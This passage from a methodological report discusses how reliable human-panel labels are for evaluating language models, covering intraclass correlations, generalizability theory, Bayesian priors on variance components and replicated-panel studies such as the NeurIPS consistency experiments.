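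The choice of coefficient depends on how the evaluation uses the labels. Consistency is enough if the score is a correlation between the model's ratings and the panel's over a set of questions, since adding a point to every label leaves a correlation unchanged. Absolute agreement is needed if the score is the average distance between the two sets of ratings, because a lenient panel then favours a lenient model. It is also needed if the evaluation applies a cut-off. If answers above 5 count as acceptable, a panel that adds a point to every rating will pass more of them. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for studies of how people rate faces. Consistency is enough to pick out the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but choosing those above a fixed score requires absolute agreement.

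The higher figure also assumes that the same panels judged every question. If each question had its own panel, differences in leniency would raise some labels and lower others instead of shifting them all together, which would distort even a ranking.

*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating the absolute-agreement and consistency coefficients along with a third, the *one-way* ICC, which ignores the identity of the raters. If all three are nearly equal, there is no sign of systematic differences between raters. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, such differences exist and the one-way ICC is misleading. In the worked example, the one-way ICC is 0.53, absolute agreement is 0.55 and consistency is 0.63. The mean square for panels is also eight times the residual mean square, and a ratio that large would occur by chance in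 about one in 800 studies if all panels were equally lenient. These panels therefore differ in leniency, but three panels give little information about how much panels in general differ.

### Generalizability theory

Educational testers have developed these ideas furthest, under the name *generalizability theory*. Its central step is to decide what would change if the measurement were repeated. Brennan's example is a writing test in which examinees respond to essay prompts and raters score every response. The examinees are the *objects of measurement*, and prompts and raters are *facets*, sets of similar conditions from which the test draws a few. In panel evaluations, the questions are the objects of measurement and panels are a facet.

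Under the theory, a first study estimates the variance components, preferably from a crossed design with many conditions of each facet. The investigator then uses them to predict the error of other designs, dividing each component by the number of conditions over which the final score averages. Brennan's hypothetical components are 0.25 for examinees, 0.06 for prompts, 0.02 for raters, 0.15 for the interaction of examinees with prompts, 0.04 for their interaction with raters, and 0.12 for the residual. With three prompts and two raters, the *generalizability coefficient*, which corresponds to consistency, is 0.74, and the *index of dependability*, which corresponds to absolute agreement, is 0.68.

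If the tester doubles the prompts to six, the *Spearman–Brown formula*, the traditional rule for predicting the reliability of a longer test, gives 0.85. The variance components give 0.82, because more prompts don't reduce the error from raters who favour particular examinees. Similarly, doubling the number of panels under one facilitator reduces the variance between panels but not the facilitator's effect on each question. The traditional formula is correct when fully independent panels are the only facet, and it reproduces the 0.79 above.

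A facet can also be *fixed*, meaning that every repetition would use the same conditions. If the tester intends always to use the same three prompts, the same data give a generalizability coefficient of 0.88 instead of 0.74, but the higher figure cannot be generalized to other prompts. Brennan concludes that reporting a reliability without the study design and the intended range of generalization can be very misleading.

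Evaluators of language models have begun to apply the theory to facets such as prompts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample from the prompting strategies in common use, and estimates how much variance comes from prompts and how much from models. It calculates each reliability coefficient from many random draws of the variance components, each compatible with the data, and uses the results to give the coefficient an interval. The method would work equally well for panels.

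### Yes-or-no verdicts

If panels only accept or reject an answer, the evaluator can calculate reliability from the rate at which two panels disagree. With acceptance coded as 1 and rejection as 0, let π be the share of all possible panels that would accept the answer to a given question. The variance of one panel's verdict on that question is π(1 − π). The probability that one of two independent panels accepts the answer and the other rejects it is 2π(1 − π). The variance on a question is therefore half the probability of disagreement, and its average over questions is *d*/2, where *d* is the overall disagreement rate.

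If a share *p* of all verdicts are yes, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Reliability is the share of this total that does not come from differences between panels on the same question, so

panel reliability = 1 − *d* / [2*p*(1 − *p*)].

Suppose two panels judge 100 answers. They both accept 31, both reject 51, and disagree on 18. Then *d* = 0.18 and *p* = 0.4, and the reliability is 1 − 0.18/0.48 = 0.625. With more than two panels, *d* is the share of disagreeing pairs, so an answer on which three panels split two to one contributes two disagreeing pairs out of three.

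This formula is an old agreement statistic in another form. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) review nine such measures in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*. They explain that most of the measures subtract the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divide by the largest possible improvement on chance. One of them, *Scott's pi*, assumes that both raters say yes equally often. In the example, chance agreement is then 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and pi is (0.82 − 0.52)/0.48, again 0.625. Pi equals the maximum likelihood estimate of an intraclass version of kappa, modelled on the ICC. *Krippendorff's alpha* adds a small-sample adjustment and comes to 0.627. The more familiar *Cohen's kappa* lets the two raters have different yes rates, so it penalizes a difference in leniency less. If one panel had accepted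 all 18 disputed answers, kappa would be 0.637.

All these coefficients depend strongly on the overall yes rate. If panels disagree on 18 percent of answers but accept only 10 percent overall, 2*p*(1 − *p*) is also 0.18 and the reliability is zero. Two panels that each accepted a random tenth of the answers would disagree just as often. Tian and colleagues mention a recommendation to also report agreement separately for yes and no verdicts. In the original example, the two rates are 62/80 = 0.78 for yes and 102/120 = 0.85 for no. If both panels accept 1 answer, both reject 81 and they disagree on 18, the rates are 0.10 and 0.90, so the panels agree about what to reject but hardly at all about what to accept.

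Price reports that in an experiment at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, two halves of the programme committee disagreed on 25.9 percent of 166 papers while aiming to accept 22.5 percent. Under the formula, these figures imply a reliability of about 0.26.

The disagreement rate is an estimate. With 100 independent questions, each judged by its own pair of panels, a rate of 0.18 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.26. If *p* stays at 0.4, reliability could be from 0.47 to 0.78.

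### How little a few panels reveal

A standard deviation calculated from a few verdicts is a very rough estimate. If *k* panels judge one question and their verdicts are normally distributed, then (*k* − 1) times the ratio of the estimated variance to the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. For three panels, the middle 95 percent of this distribution runs from 0.051 to 7.38. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation therefore runs from √(2/7.38) = 0.52 to √(2/0.051) = 6.3 times the estimate. The table gives the corresponding limits for other numbers of panels.

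| Data | Degrees of freedom | Lower limit (× estimate) | Upper limit (× estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 panels | 1 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 panels | 2 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 panels | 4 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 panels | 9 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 panels | 19 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| 50 questions, each with its own 2 panels | 50 | 0.84 | 1.24 |

The intervals are lopsided because a few panels can easily agree by luck. The three panels in the report's first example returned 5, 6 and 7, which have a standard deviation of 1. The interval runs from 0.52 to 6.3, but the standard deviation of scores between 0 and 10 cannot exceed 5, so three verdicts on one question place almost no upper limit on how much panels vary.

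Small estimates are particularly suspect. With three panels, the estimated variance is less than a tenth of the true variance in about one study out of ten. *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results* (Clauser, Margolis and Clauser, 2014) reports six exercises in which three panels each set a pass mark, and in some of them the panel effect was negligible. Any one of those results could easily be due to chance. If the six exercises had a common variance, pooling them would provide twelve degrees of freedom and narrow the 95% limits on the true standard deviation to 0.72 and 1.65 times the estimate.

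Pooling over questions works in the same way. When 50 questions each have their own two panels, half the squared difference between a question's two verdicts estimates the between-panel variance. Each estimate has one degree of freedom and is nearly worthless alone, but their average has 50 degrees of freedom. This requires 100 panels in total, but only two per question.

The pooled figure is an average over questions. If half of them have a between-panel variance of 0.5 and half a variance of 3.5, the average is 2.0, which describes neither half. The stated limits are also too narrow in this example, because the standard error of the pooled variance is 25 percent larger than the chi-squared calculation implies. Occasional extreme verdicts also make the limits too narrow. An evaluator who suspects that panels disagree more on contested questions should at least pool those questions separately.

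The gain disappears if the same two panels judge all 50 questions. Every difference between their verdicts then includes the same gap in leniency, so the 50 questions provide only one observation of how much panels vary in leniency. Suppose leniency accounts for more of the variance than in the worked example, with a leniency variance of 1.5 and a remainder variance of 0.525, so that the true between-panel variance is again 2.025. As the number of questions grows, the pooled estimate stabilizes at 0.525 plus half the squared gap in leniency between these two panels, rather than at 2.025. For 95 percent of pairs, that total is between 0.53 and 8.1.

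The same limitation applies to the worked example, whose three panels made 60 judgments. The remainder has 38 degrees of freedom, which is ample, but leniency has only two. A 95 percent interval for the expected value of the panels' mean square runs from 3.3 to 474, so the standard deviation of leniency could be anywhere from 0.30 to 4.9 points. If the other two variances equal their estimates, the absolute agreement of a single panel, estimated at 0.55, could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.61.

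Consistency does not depend on leniency and is estimated much more precisely, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.81. An exact interval for absolute agreement is harder to construct because it depends on all three mean squares. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* compares the available methods by simulation, but no method can make up for having only three panels.

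### Zero and negative estimates

Analysis of variance estimates the leniency variance by subtraction, so the estimate can be negative. If the panels' mean square had been 1.0 instead of 12.0, the estimate would have been (1.0 − 1.5)/20 = −0.025. If the true variances equal those in the worked example, about 12 percent of studies with three panels and 20 questions will give a negative estimate, even though a panel's leniency typically differs from the average by 0.7 points. If the true leniency variance is 0.1 instead, about 35 percent of such studies will give a negative estimate.

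Most software uses a likelihood method, which finds the variances that make the observed verdicts most probable and reports zero rather than a negative value. Ordinary *maximum likelihood* does not account for the overall mean being estimated from the same data, so its estimates of the variance between panels are too low when there are few panels. *Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) corrects for this. In balanced data it gives the same answer as the analysis of variance unless that answer is negative. For the twelve ratings by three panels of four in the first example, REML estimates the variance due to panel membership as 0.5, and maximum likelihood estimates it as 0.17. Maximum likelihood also returns zero more often than REML.

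A zero estimate is compatible with substantial differences between panels. With a mean square of 1.0 for panels, a leniency variance of zero has the highest likelihood, but a variance of 0.525 has 22 percent of that likelihood, which is too much to rule it out. An evaluator who uses the zero in later calculations treats all panels as equally lenient and reports absolute agreement as if it were consistency.

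When the question variance is estimated at zero, the reliability coefficient is also zero. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) examines how such a result misled researchers studying grant review. In a mock review of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded, the reliability of individual reviewers was estimated at exactly zero, with an interval reaching only to 0.14. Another publication later cited this result as support for the view that peer review is completely arbitrary.

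Erosheva and colleagues obtained the scores that reviewers gave, before any panel discussion, to applications of every quality. Reliability for a single reviewer was 0.34 among 2,076 NIH applications and 0.37 among 72 applications to a programme reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Averaging three reviewers' scores raised these figures to 0.61 and 0.64. But when they kept fewer than about the top 69 percent of applications by rating, the REML estimate of reliability was exactly zero in both data sets. Reviewers disagreed as much as before, but the remaining applications differed too little for those differences to be detectable amid the disagreement. The selection exaggerates the drop somewhat, because they ranked the applications by the same scores they used to calculate reliability.

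A benchmark designer can do the same thing by accident when discarding the questions with the clearest verdicts to keep the hard ones. The between-panel variance is better for comparing benchmarks because it does not depend on how much the questions differ.

A variance estimate of zero can also arise by chance alone. Erosheva and colleagues illustrate this with variances estimated from 55 highly rated proposals with three reviewers each: 0.015 between proposals and 0.386 within them. If those were the true values, REML would estimate the variance between proposals as zero in about a third of samples. This happens mainly because each proposal has few reviewers, and an evaluator with two or three panels per question has the same problem.

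An evaluator who plans to average variance estimates from several benchmarks should keep the negative ones. Replacing them with zero removes errors in one direction but not the other, so the average comes out too high.

### Weakly informative priors

An evaluator usually knows something about panels before seeing any verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 10, for example, a leniency standard deviation of exactly zero is implausible, and so is one of 8 points. *Bayesian* analysis uses this knowledge. The analyst starts with a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each value is in advance, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data to obtain a *posterior distribution* over the possible values. A *weakly informative* prior deliberately contains less information than the analyst has, and serves mainly to exclude absurd answers.

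Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends starting with a uniform prior on the standard deviation between groups (here, panels), which treats all values as equally plausible. This prior needs at least three panels. With *k* panels, the likelihood of a very large standard deviation σ falls in proportion to 1/σ^(*k* − 1). For two panels that is 1/σ, which has infinite area under its tail, so the posterior would put all its weight on infinitely large values. With three panels the area is finite but the tail is still very long, and Gelman warns that with fewer than about five groups the uniform prior tends to overestimate the standard deviation.

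Gelman demonstrated the problem with data from experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university admission test. With eight schools, the uniform prior gave a sensible posterior for the variation between schools. With only the first three schools, the posterior extended to values far too large to be credible. Gelman then used a *half-Cauchy* prior, which is highest at zero and declines slowly. Its one adjustable number is its *scale*, and half its probability lies below that value. He set the scale at 25 test points, slightly more than he expected the variation to be, which removed most of the unrealistic tail.

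He advises against a popular alternative, the *inverse-gamma* prior on the variance with both parameters set to a small number such as 0.001. Analysts chose it because it seemed to contain almost no information and made computation easy, but when the variance may be close to zero, the result depends heavily on which small number they use. Polson and Scott, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. Simulation results are slightly more mixed. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found that half-*t* priors, which include the half-Cauchy, mostly gave less biased estimates of standard deviations, but that inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage. According to *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel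 Models* (2025), inverse-gamma parameters of 0.01 tend to shrink estimates towards zero, and uniform priors allow implausibly large ones.

Evaluators who do not want a full Bayesian analysis can also use a simpler method. *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) adds a penalty to the likelihood that makes a zero estimate impossible. In its default form, the method maximizes the likelihood multiplied by the standard deviation being estimated. Where maximum likelihood would give zero, the new estimate is about one standard error above zero, so it remains compatible with the data.

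The table shows the results of these methods for the standard deviation of leniency with three panels and 20 questions. The panels' mean square is 12.0 in the worked example and 1.0 in the unlucky version, and the remainder variance is 1.5 in both cases. For the Bayesian methods, the estimate is the posterior median, and the upper limit is the value that the standard deviation has a 2.5 percent probability of exceeding.

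| Method | Mean square 12.0: estimate | Upper limit | Mean square 1.0: estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REML | 0.72 | – | 0 | – |
| Penalty of Chung and colleagues | 1.1 | – | 0.37 | – |
| Uniform prior | 1.5 | 34 | 0.38 | 9.5 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 2 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.83 | 3.1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Inverse-gamma, 0.01 | 0.83 | 4.4 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Inverse-gamma, 0.001 | 0.81 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 1.1 |

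The uniform prior is unsuitable here because it gives an upper limit of 34 points on a ten-point scale. The inverse-gamma results support Gelman's warning. Changing that prior's parameters from 0.01 to 0.001 makes almost no difference when the data indicate clear differences in leniency, but halves the estimate when they do not. In the unlucky case, the penalized estimate of 0.37 is close to the median under the uniform prior, and Chung and colleagues found that the two are generally close. In the other case, they do not match well because three panels are too few.

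Repeating the analysis with another reasonable prior is the simplest way to find out how much of an answer comes from the data. In the unlucky case, doubling the half-Cauchy scale from 1 to 2 moves the estimate only from 0.25 to 0.30, but raises the upper limit from 1.5 to 2.1. So the claim that panels probably differ little in leniency is fairly secure, but the exact upper limit depends largely on the analyst's choice of prior. That limit matters for the labels because, if the question variance is 2.5, the two upper limits correspond to an absolute agreement of 0.40 and 0.30 for a single panel, compared with 0.63 if leniency did not vary.

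Gelman also suggests a visual check, drawing the prior and the posterior on the same graph. For the eight schools, the posterior under an inverse-gamma prior with parameters of 1 had nearly the same shape as the prior, a sign that the data had contributed little in that range. Erosheva and colleagues found that the prior had less influence as they used more data. Their Bayesian estimate of reliability was almost identical to the REML estimate when they used all 72 applications in the smaller data set, but the prior noticeably affected the result when they used fewer than 30 percent of them, about 20 applications. An evaluator with three panels should also expect the prior to affect the estimate, and can report the estimate under two or three priors to show how much it changes.

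## How much replicated panels have differed

In a handful of studies, researchers gave the same material to several panels and recorded how far the verdicts spread. An evaluator with only three panels can base part of the prior on these results, and so can someone who is planning an evaluation and has no panels yet. The figures need some care because the studies differ in what a replication replaced, and because most report an agreement coefficient, which depends on the questions as much as on the panels.

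### Four panels for the same grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses panels of scientists to help decide which research to fund. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers and formed four panels of 8 to 12 members, one of which met by video. They sent each of 25 cancer-research applications to between two and four of the panels. In every panel, three assigned reviewers read each application and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the half of its applications with the best initial scores. The three reviewers announced their final scores aloud, the other members scored privately, and the verdict was the mean of all members' scores.

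The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also works for numerical scores. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before the meetings. After discussion, it averaged 0.67 among members of the same panel but was −0.05 between the final scores of different panels, so reviewers had come to agree with their own panel but not with the others.

An alpha is hard to reuse in another study, but the paper also lists every panel's score for every application, which allows a direct estimate of the between-panel variance. Twelve applications received final scores from two or more panels, and verdicts on the same application had a variance of 0.87, or a standard deviation of 0.93 points. One application received 2.0 from one panel, 2.9 from another and 5.0 from a third. With 21 degrees of freedom, the true standard deviation would be between about 0.7 and 1.3, but the real uncertainty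 is larger because the same four panels produced all the scores.

The applications' average listed scores varied slightly less than disagreement between panels alone would produce, so the estimated variance between applications is zero. If the applications were about equally good, members of one panel could agree on which were better only because of something they shared that the other panels did not. The alpha of 0.67 within panels is therefore also a rough estimate of the member correlation. With ten members, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.67, or about 7, so a panel of ten provides about as much information as one and a half independent reviewers.

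Pier and colleagues also concluded that discussion made the panels differ more. For the twelve applications, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after it (p = 0.051). Much of this growth is probably an artefact, because a panel discussed an application only if its own three reviewers had scored it well. The comparison therefore leaves out panels whose first scores were unfavourable, which makes the remaining first scores look more alike. The variance between panels in first scores was 0.20 for the discussed applications, but 0.64 for all 25. An increase from 0.64 to 0.87 could easily be due to chance.

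A safer conclusion is that discussion did not make the verdicts more consistent. Each final score averaged the ratings of about ten people instead of three, which would have reduced the variance from 0.64 to about 0.2 if all ten had judged independently. Pier and colleagues cite a similar result from Finland, where Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability.

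Video recordings show one way panels can diverge. Pier and colleagues counted 71 occasions when members discussed what a score should mean. In one panel, all three reviewers of an application had announced a final score of 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for something with such serious problems. One after another, they changed it to 5, a worse score. Another panel's reviewers had started from the same average, 3.0, and ended there. The chair's panel had the most favourable first scores of the four, but on the ten applications it shared with other panels, its final scores were on average 0.7 points worse than theirs. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report that panels with more talk of this kind also converged more, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. With only four panels, this is weak evidence that the talk caused the convergence.

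### When all the applications are good

All 25 applications eventually won funding. Sixteen succeeded at the first attempt, and the panels saw the original, unsuccessful versions of the other nine. The pool therefore had the kind of restricted range that can reduce a reliability estimate to zero, as the previous section showed.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee raise this objection in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. They were responding to a later paper by Pier's team on the agreement of individual reviewers, but the objection applies equally to the panels. They advise against estimating reliability from such samples, and recommend that anyone who does so call the result "local".

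Published coefficients for grant review vary widely. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* mentions seven earlier studies with ICCs for averaged reviewers between 0.00 and 0.50. Several of those studies covered only the best applications, and this restricted range is probably one reason for the variation.

The objection explains the alpha of −0.05, but does not remove the variance of 0.87. Suppose the same four panels had judged applications whose true quality varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If they disagreed exactly as much as before, the panel reliability would be

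1.5² / (1.5² + 0.87) = 0.72.

From the coefficients alone, a reader would think that −0.05 and 0.72 came from very different panels. An evaluator who publishes an ICC should therefore also publish the variance components, so that others can work out the reliability for their own questions.

The disagreement still matters even though the range is restricted. A funder that can support one application in ten has to choose among good ones, and an evaluator may have to choose between two good models. Erosheva and colleagues accept that this finer question matters, but they argue that scores from reviewers asked to judge the whole range cannot settle it, because reviewers who knew they were comparing only strong proposals might have used the scale differently.

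### Panels that set pass marks

Examination boards often convene a single panel to set a pass mark because several would be expensive, and they assume another panel would have chosen much the same mark. Clauser and colleagues ran six exercises with three panels each, and in four of them differences between panels made up a large part of the error variance. The negligible effects in the other two could be due to chance.

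Each panel also met on a different occasion, so these panel effects include any effects of the occasion itself. Clauser and colleagues conclude that the variability within one panel is best treated as a lower bound on the variability between replications. For scale, the cut scores of the New South Wales teachers described earlier varied from year to year with standard deviations of 1 to 4.6 marks out of 100.

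A Swedish study looks much more reassuring. Dentists trained outside the European Union must pass a theory examination to practise in Sweden, and teachers at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm set its pass mark. *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests* (Dalum, Paulsson and colleagues, 2024) compared their ratings of three examinations, with 267 questions in total, with those of ten teachers from Malmö University. The raters judged whether a barely qualified dentist would answer each question correctly, choosing yes, no or maybe. The panels' average ratings correlated at 0.88. The Stockholm pass marks were between 73 and 75 percent, and the Malmö ones between 72 and 74.

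The organisers had dropped both the training and the consensus meeting to save time, so every teacher on these panels rated alone. The study therefore shows how closely the averages of panels of about ten independent experts can agree, and does not contradict Clauser and colleagues. It would be a useful baseline for a study that added discussion to the same task.

The correlation measures only consistency, so the evidence on strictness comes from the pass marks. A gap of about one percentage point gives an estimated standard deviation between panels of 0.7 points, but with only two panels the true value could be many times larger. The Malmö panel rated all three examinations, so the three comparisons are not independent.

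The panels agreed closely, but their ratings had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.45 with how well the examinees did on each question. Two panels that share a misconception about which questions are easy will appear to confirm each other's mistaken labels.

### Two committees for the same paper

The largest replications come from NeurIPS, the conference formerly called NIPS, whose organisers twice sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report both experiments. In the first, the 2014 experiment mentioned in the previous section, the committees accepted 25 percent of the papers instead of their target of 22.5 percent. Random decisions would have produced 37.5 percent disagreement, compared with the actual 25.9 percent, so the panel reliability is

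1 − 0.259/0.375 = 0.31.

This is slightly higher than the earlier figure of 0.26, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.49.

The 2021 experiment was five times larger. The organisers randomly split the reviewers of each duplicated paper into two committees, assigned each a different area chair, and did not tell them that a copy existed. Of 882 papers, 203 (23.0 percent) were accepted by only one committee, compared with 35.1 percent expected from random decisions. This gives a reliability of 0.35, with an interval from about 0.27 to 0.43. Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing the first reviews, and the analysis counts these as agreed rejections. Excluding them lowers the reliability to 0.31. Reliability had hardly changed in seven years, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

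This replication changed the reviewers and their discussion but kept the same paper, instructions and reviewer pool. The authors' replies to the reviews varied slightly between copies. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, mention 50 papers whose authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores, which may have increased the disagreement.

The committees' average scores agreed better than their decisions did, with a correlation of 0.586. The lower agreement on decisions is compatible with that correlation, because two nearly identical scores can fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold. If the scores are normally distributed and each committee accepts its top 22.7 percent, a score correlation of 0.586 implies a decision reliability of only 0.37. A reliability measured on yes-or-no verdicts therefore doesn't apply to panels that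 return mean ratings, or vice versa.

Much of the disagreement was about borderline papers. Committee chairs had marked some decisions as ones that could go either way, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues no longer counted disagreements that such a mark could explain, the rate fell from 23.0 to 16.0 percent. The two committees agreed less when selection was stricter. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation and agreed on three, which gives a reliability of about 0.08.

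For 24 papers, one committee was unanimously for acceptance and the other unanimously for rejection. An evaluator with only one of the two committees would have seen no sign of doubt about the label.

As in the grant panels, discussion did not bring the committees closer together. The correlation between their scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. One explanation is that discussion often changes little. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10 to 13 percent of grant proposals across the funding line.

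### The same jury on two similar cases

All these replications used new people, so they cannot separate composition variance from process variance. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, kept the people the same. Their online juries discussed a case and later met again to discuss a similar one. The software gave the jurors new pseudonyms for the second meeting so they would not realise they had deliberated together before.

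The juries were as consistent as individuals deciding alone, although earlier research had led the experimenters to expect that chance events early in a discussion would lead the same jury to different decisions. The experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, and juries repeated their earlier decision about 63 percent of the time, according to a summary by the legal publisher JD Supra. When the experimenters combined individual opinions without discussion, the figure was about 46 percent.

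If we treat the verdicts as yes or no, a 37 percent rate of change corresponds to a variance of 0.185, out of a maximum of 0.25. As an estimate of process variance, this could be too high, because the second case was similar to the first but not identical, and some changes of verdict may have been right. It could also be too low, because the jurors could remember the arguments from their first discussion even if they did not recognise each other, which would make the second verdict less independent. The 46 percent suggests that the differences between cases mattered, because two independent yes-or-no verdicts with the same chance of a yes agree at least half the time.

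Hu and colleagues also found that the juries were consistent partly because of polarization, as discussion strengthened the opinion that most members already held. This makes a jury's verdict easier to repeat with the same members, but not with new ones. Suppose 60 percent of a population would initially say yes, and a jury of five always adopts its initial majority view. Reconvening the same jury would then give the same verdict every time, so the process variance is zero. Yet 68 percent of juries would say yes and 32 percent no, so two juries with different members would disagree on the label 43 percent of the time.

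### Citizens who answer in private

The best data on citizens, rather than experts, discussing a question of values come from a randomised trial reported in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015). In 2012, 961 participants in four US regions met in 76 groups to discuss whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits. Three of the four formats had groups of 12, and the fourth had panels of 24 to 30 that met for two and a half days. The groups read common background materials, and the facilitators followed a step-by-step guide for each format.

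Participants completed surveys on their own before and after the discussions. The correlation within groups was mostly below 0.02 for the outcomes studied, so the researchers analysed participants as if they were independent.

A correlation of 0.02 is small but not entirely negligible. In a group of 12, the design effect is 1.22, so the usual standard error is about 10 percent too small. In a panel of 25, it is about 18 percent too small. Even with 76 groups, the standard error of an estimated correlation this small is about 0.02, so a true value of 0.05 would not be surprising. The trial's main outcomes were changes in knowledge and attitudes between the surveys, and the correlation for final ratings may differ somewhat.

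Small citizen panels could still differ noticeably despite the low figure. If individual ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, the means of 12-person groups have a standard deviation of 0.32 when the correlation is 0.02, and 0.29 when it is zero. Most of this variation arises because 12 people are a small sample, and larger panels would reduce it.

Luskin and colleagues analysed 21 Deliberative Polls, which had 372 small groups in total, with about 15 members each. The analysis covers changes within groups and does not report the variance between groups, but two of its results allow rough limits on the member correlation.

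The lower figure comes from the small fall in the spread of opinion within groups, described earlier. If the standard deviation started at 0.25 and members only moved towards their own group's average, the resulting member correlation would be less than 0.01. But a whole group can also shift without its members becoming more alike, and the fall in spread would not reflect that shift.

The higher figure allows for such shifts. On a typical issue, individuals moved by 0.203 in either direction, and group averages moved by 0.092. If the changes are roughly normal, chance differences among 15 people explain only part of the groups' movement. The rest has a standard deviation of about 0.1, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 among members' changes of opinion. This probably overstates how much groups differ, because it includes shifts that all the groups in a poll made together, for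 instance because they had read the same briefing.

### What an evaluator can borrow

The table lists what each study kept the same and the figure that is most useful for planning.

| Study | Panels and task | Held constant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | 4 panels of 8–12 scientists; grant applications scored 1–9 | Applications, scoring rules | Standard deviation between panels 0.93; member correlation about 0.67 |
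| Clauser and colleagues | 6 exercises with 3 expert panels each; pass marks | Examination, method | Panels a large share of error variance in 4 of 6 |
| Dalum and colleagues | 2 panels of 10–12 dental teachers, no discussion; 267 exam questions | Questions, rating method | Correlation 0.88; pass marks about 1 point apart |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 2 committees for each of 166 papers; accept or reject | Paper, instructions | 25.9% disagreement; reliability 0.31 |
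| NeurIPS 2021 | 2 committees for each of 882 papers; accept or reject | Paper, instructions, reviewer pool | 23.0% disagreement; reliability 0.35 |
| Hu and colleagues | Online juries that met twice; similar cases | Members | Same decision about 63% of the time |
| Carman and colleagues | 76 citizen groups, mostly of 12; limits on medical choice | Background materials, facilitator guides | Member correlation mostly below 0.02 |
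| Luskin and colleagues | 372 citizen groups of about 15; policy issues | Briefing and experts within each poll | Member correlation roughly 0.01 to 0.15 |

The member correlation was about 0.67 for scientists and close to zero for citizens, but the procedures also differed, so the gap doesn't show that experts influence each other more than citizens do. In the grant panels, three people announced their scores aloud, and the other members were expected to stay within that range or declare that they had not. The citizens had no joint decision to make and answered a survey privately. An evaluator choosing a study for comparison should therefore look for a similar way of reaching a verdict first and similar members second. For citizens who give private ratings, 0.02 to 0.15 is a reasonable range for planning. For citizens who announce their positions and settle on a common score, the grant panels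 are probably the better guide, even though their members were scientists.

The standard deviation between panels depends a good deal on the correlation between members. With 12 members whose final ratings have a standard deviation of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation between panels is 0.64 for a correlation of 0.02, 0.94 for 0.15, and 1.7 for 0.67. The grant panels' 0.93 points on a nine-point scale is equivalent to 1.2 points on this scale. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 fits all of these values reasonably well.

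Reliability figures from expert panels are harder to apply to questions of value. The Swedish dental teachers had all trained for the same profession, and their questions had correct answers. Citizens who disagree about how much freedom patients should have may not share a standard for judging answers. Even among experts, ethical judgments were less repeatable than technical ones in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for possible ethical problems and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Reliability was about 0.11 for the flags and 0.35 for the decisions to accept. However, a flag is not a verdict reached by discussion, and some of the gap may reflect unclear instructions, because reviewers were unsure what to flag.

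Replacing citizens with experts can also change the target value, and borrowing a variance doesn't correct for that. In *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*, a panel of scientists and a panel that included community members discussed four of the same grant proposals. Both started with the same reviewers' scores and comments, but they described the strengths and weaknesses differently and made different scoring decisions on all four. The community members may have caused the difference, but with only one panel of each kind, it could also be ordinary variation between panels, which was nearly a full point in the experiment by Pier and colleagues. An evaluator needs several panels of each kind to find out whether citizens would give different labels from experts.

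## Choosing the number of panels, members and questions

A further panel counts as a replication only if the evaluator redraws everything they want to generalise over. It needs its own recruitment draw, facilitator and session, and nobody in it should know what the other panels decided. If the label should also hold for other briefing materials, somebody else has to write a new briefing.

### What the panels share

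Organisers save money by sharing some of these things between panels. The table lists what they then leave out of the between-panel variance.

| Shared by all panels | Variance missed |
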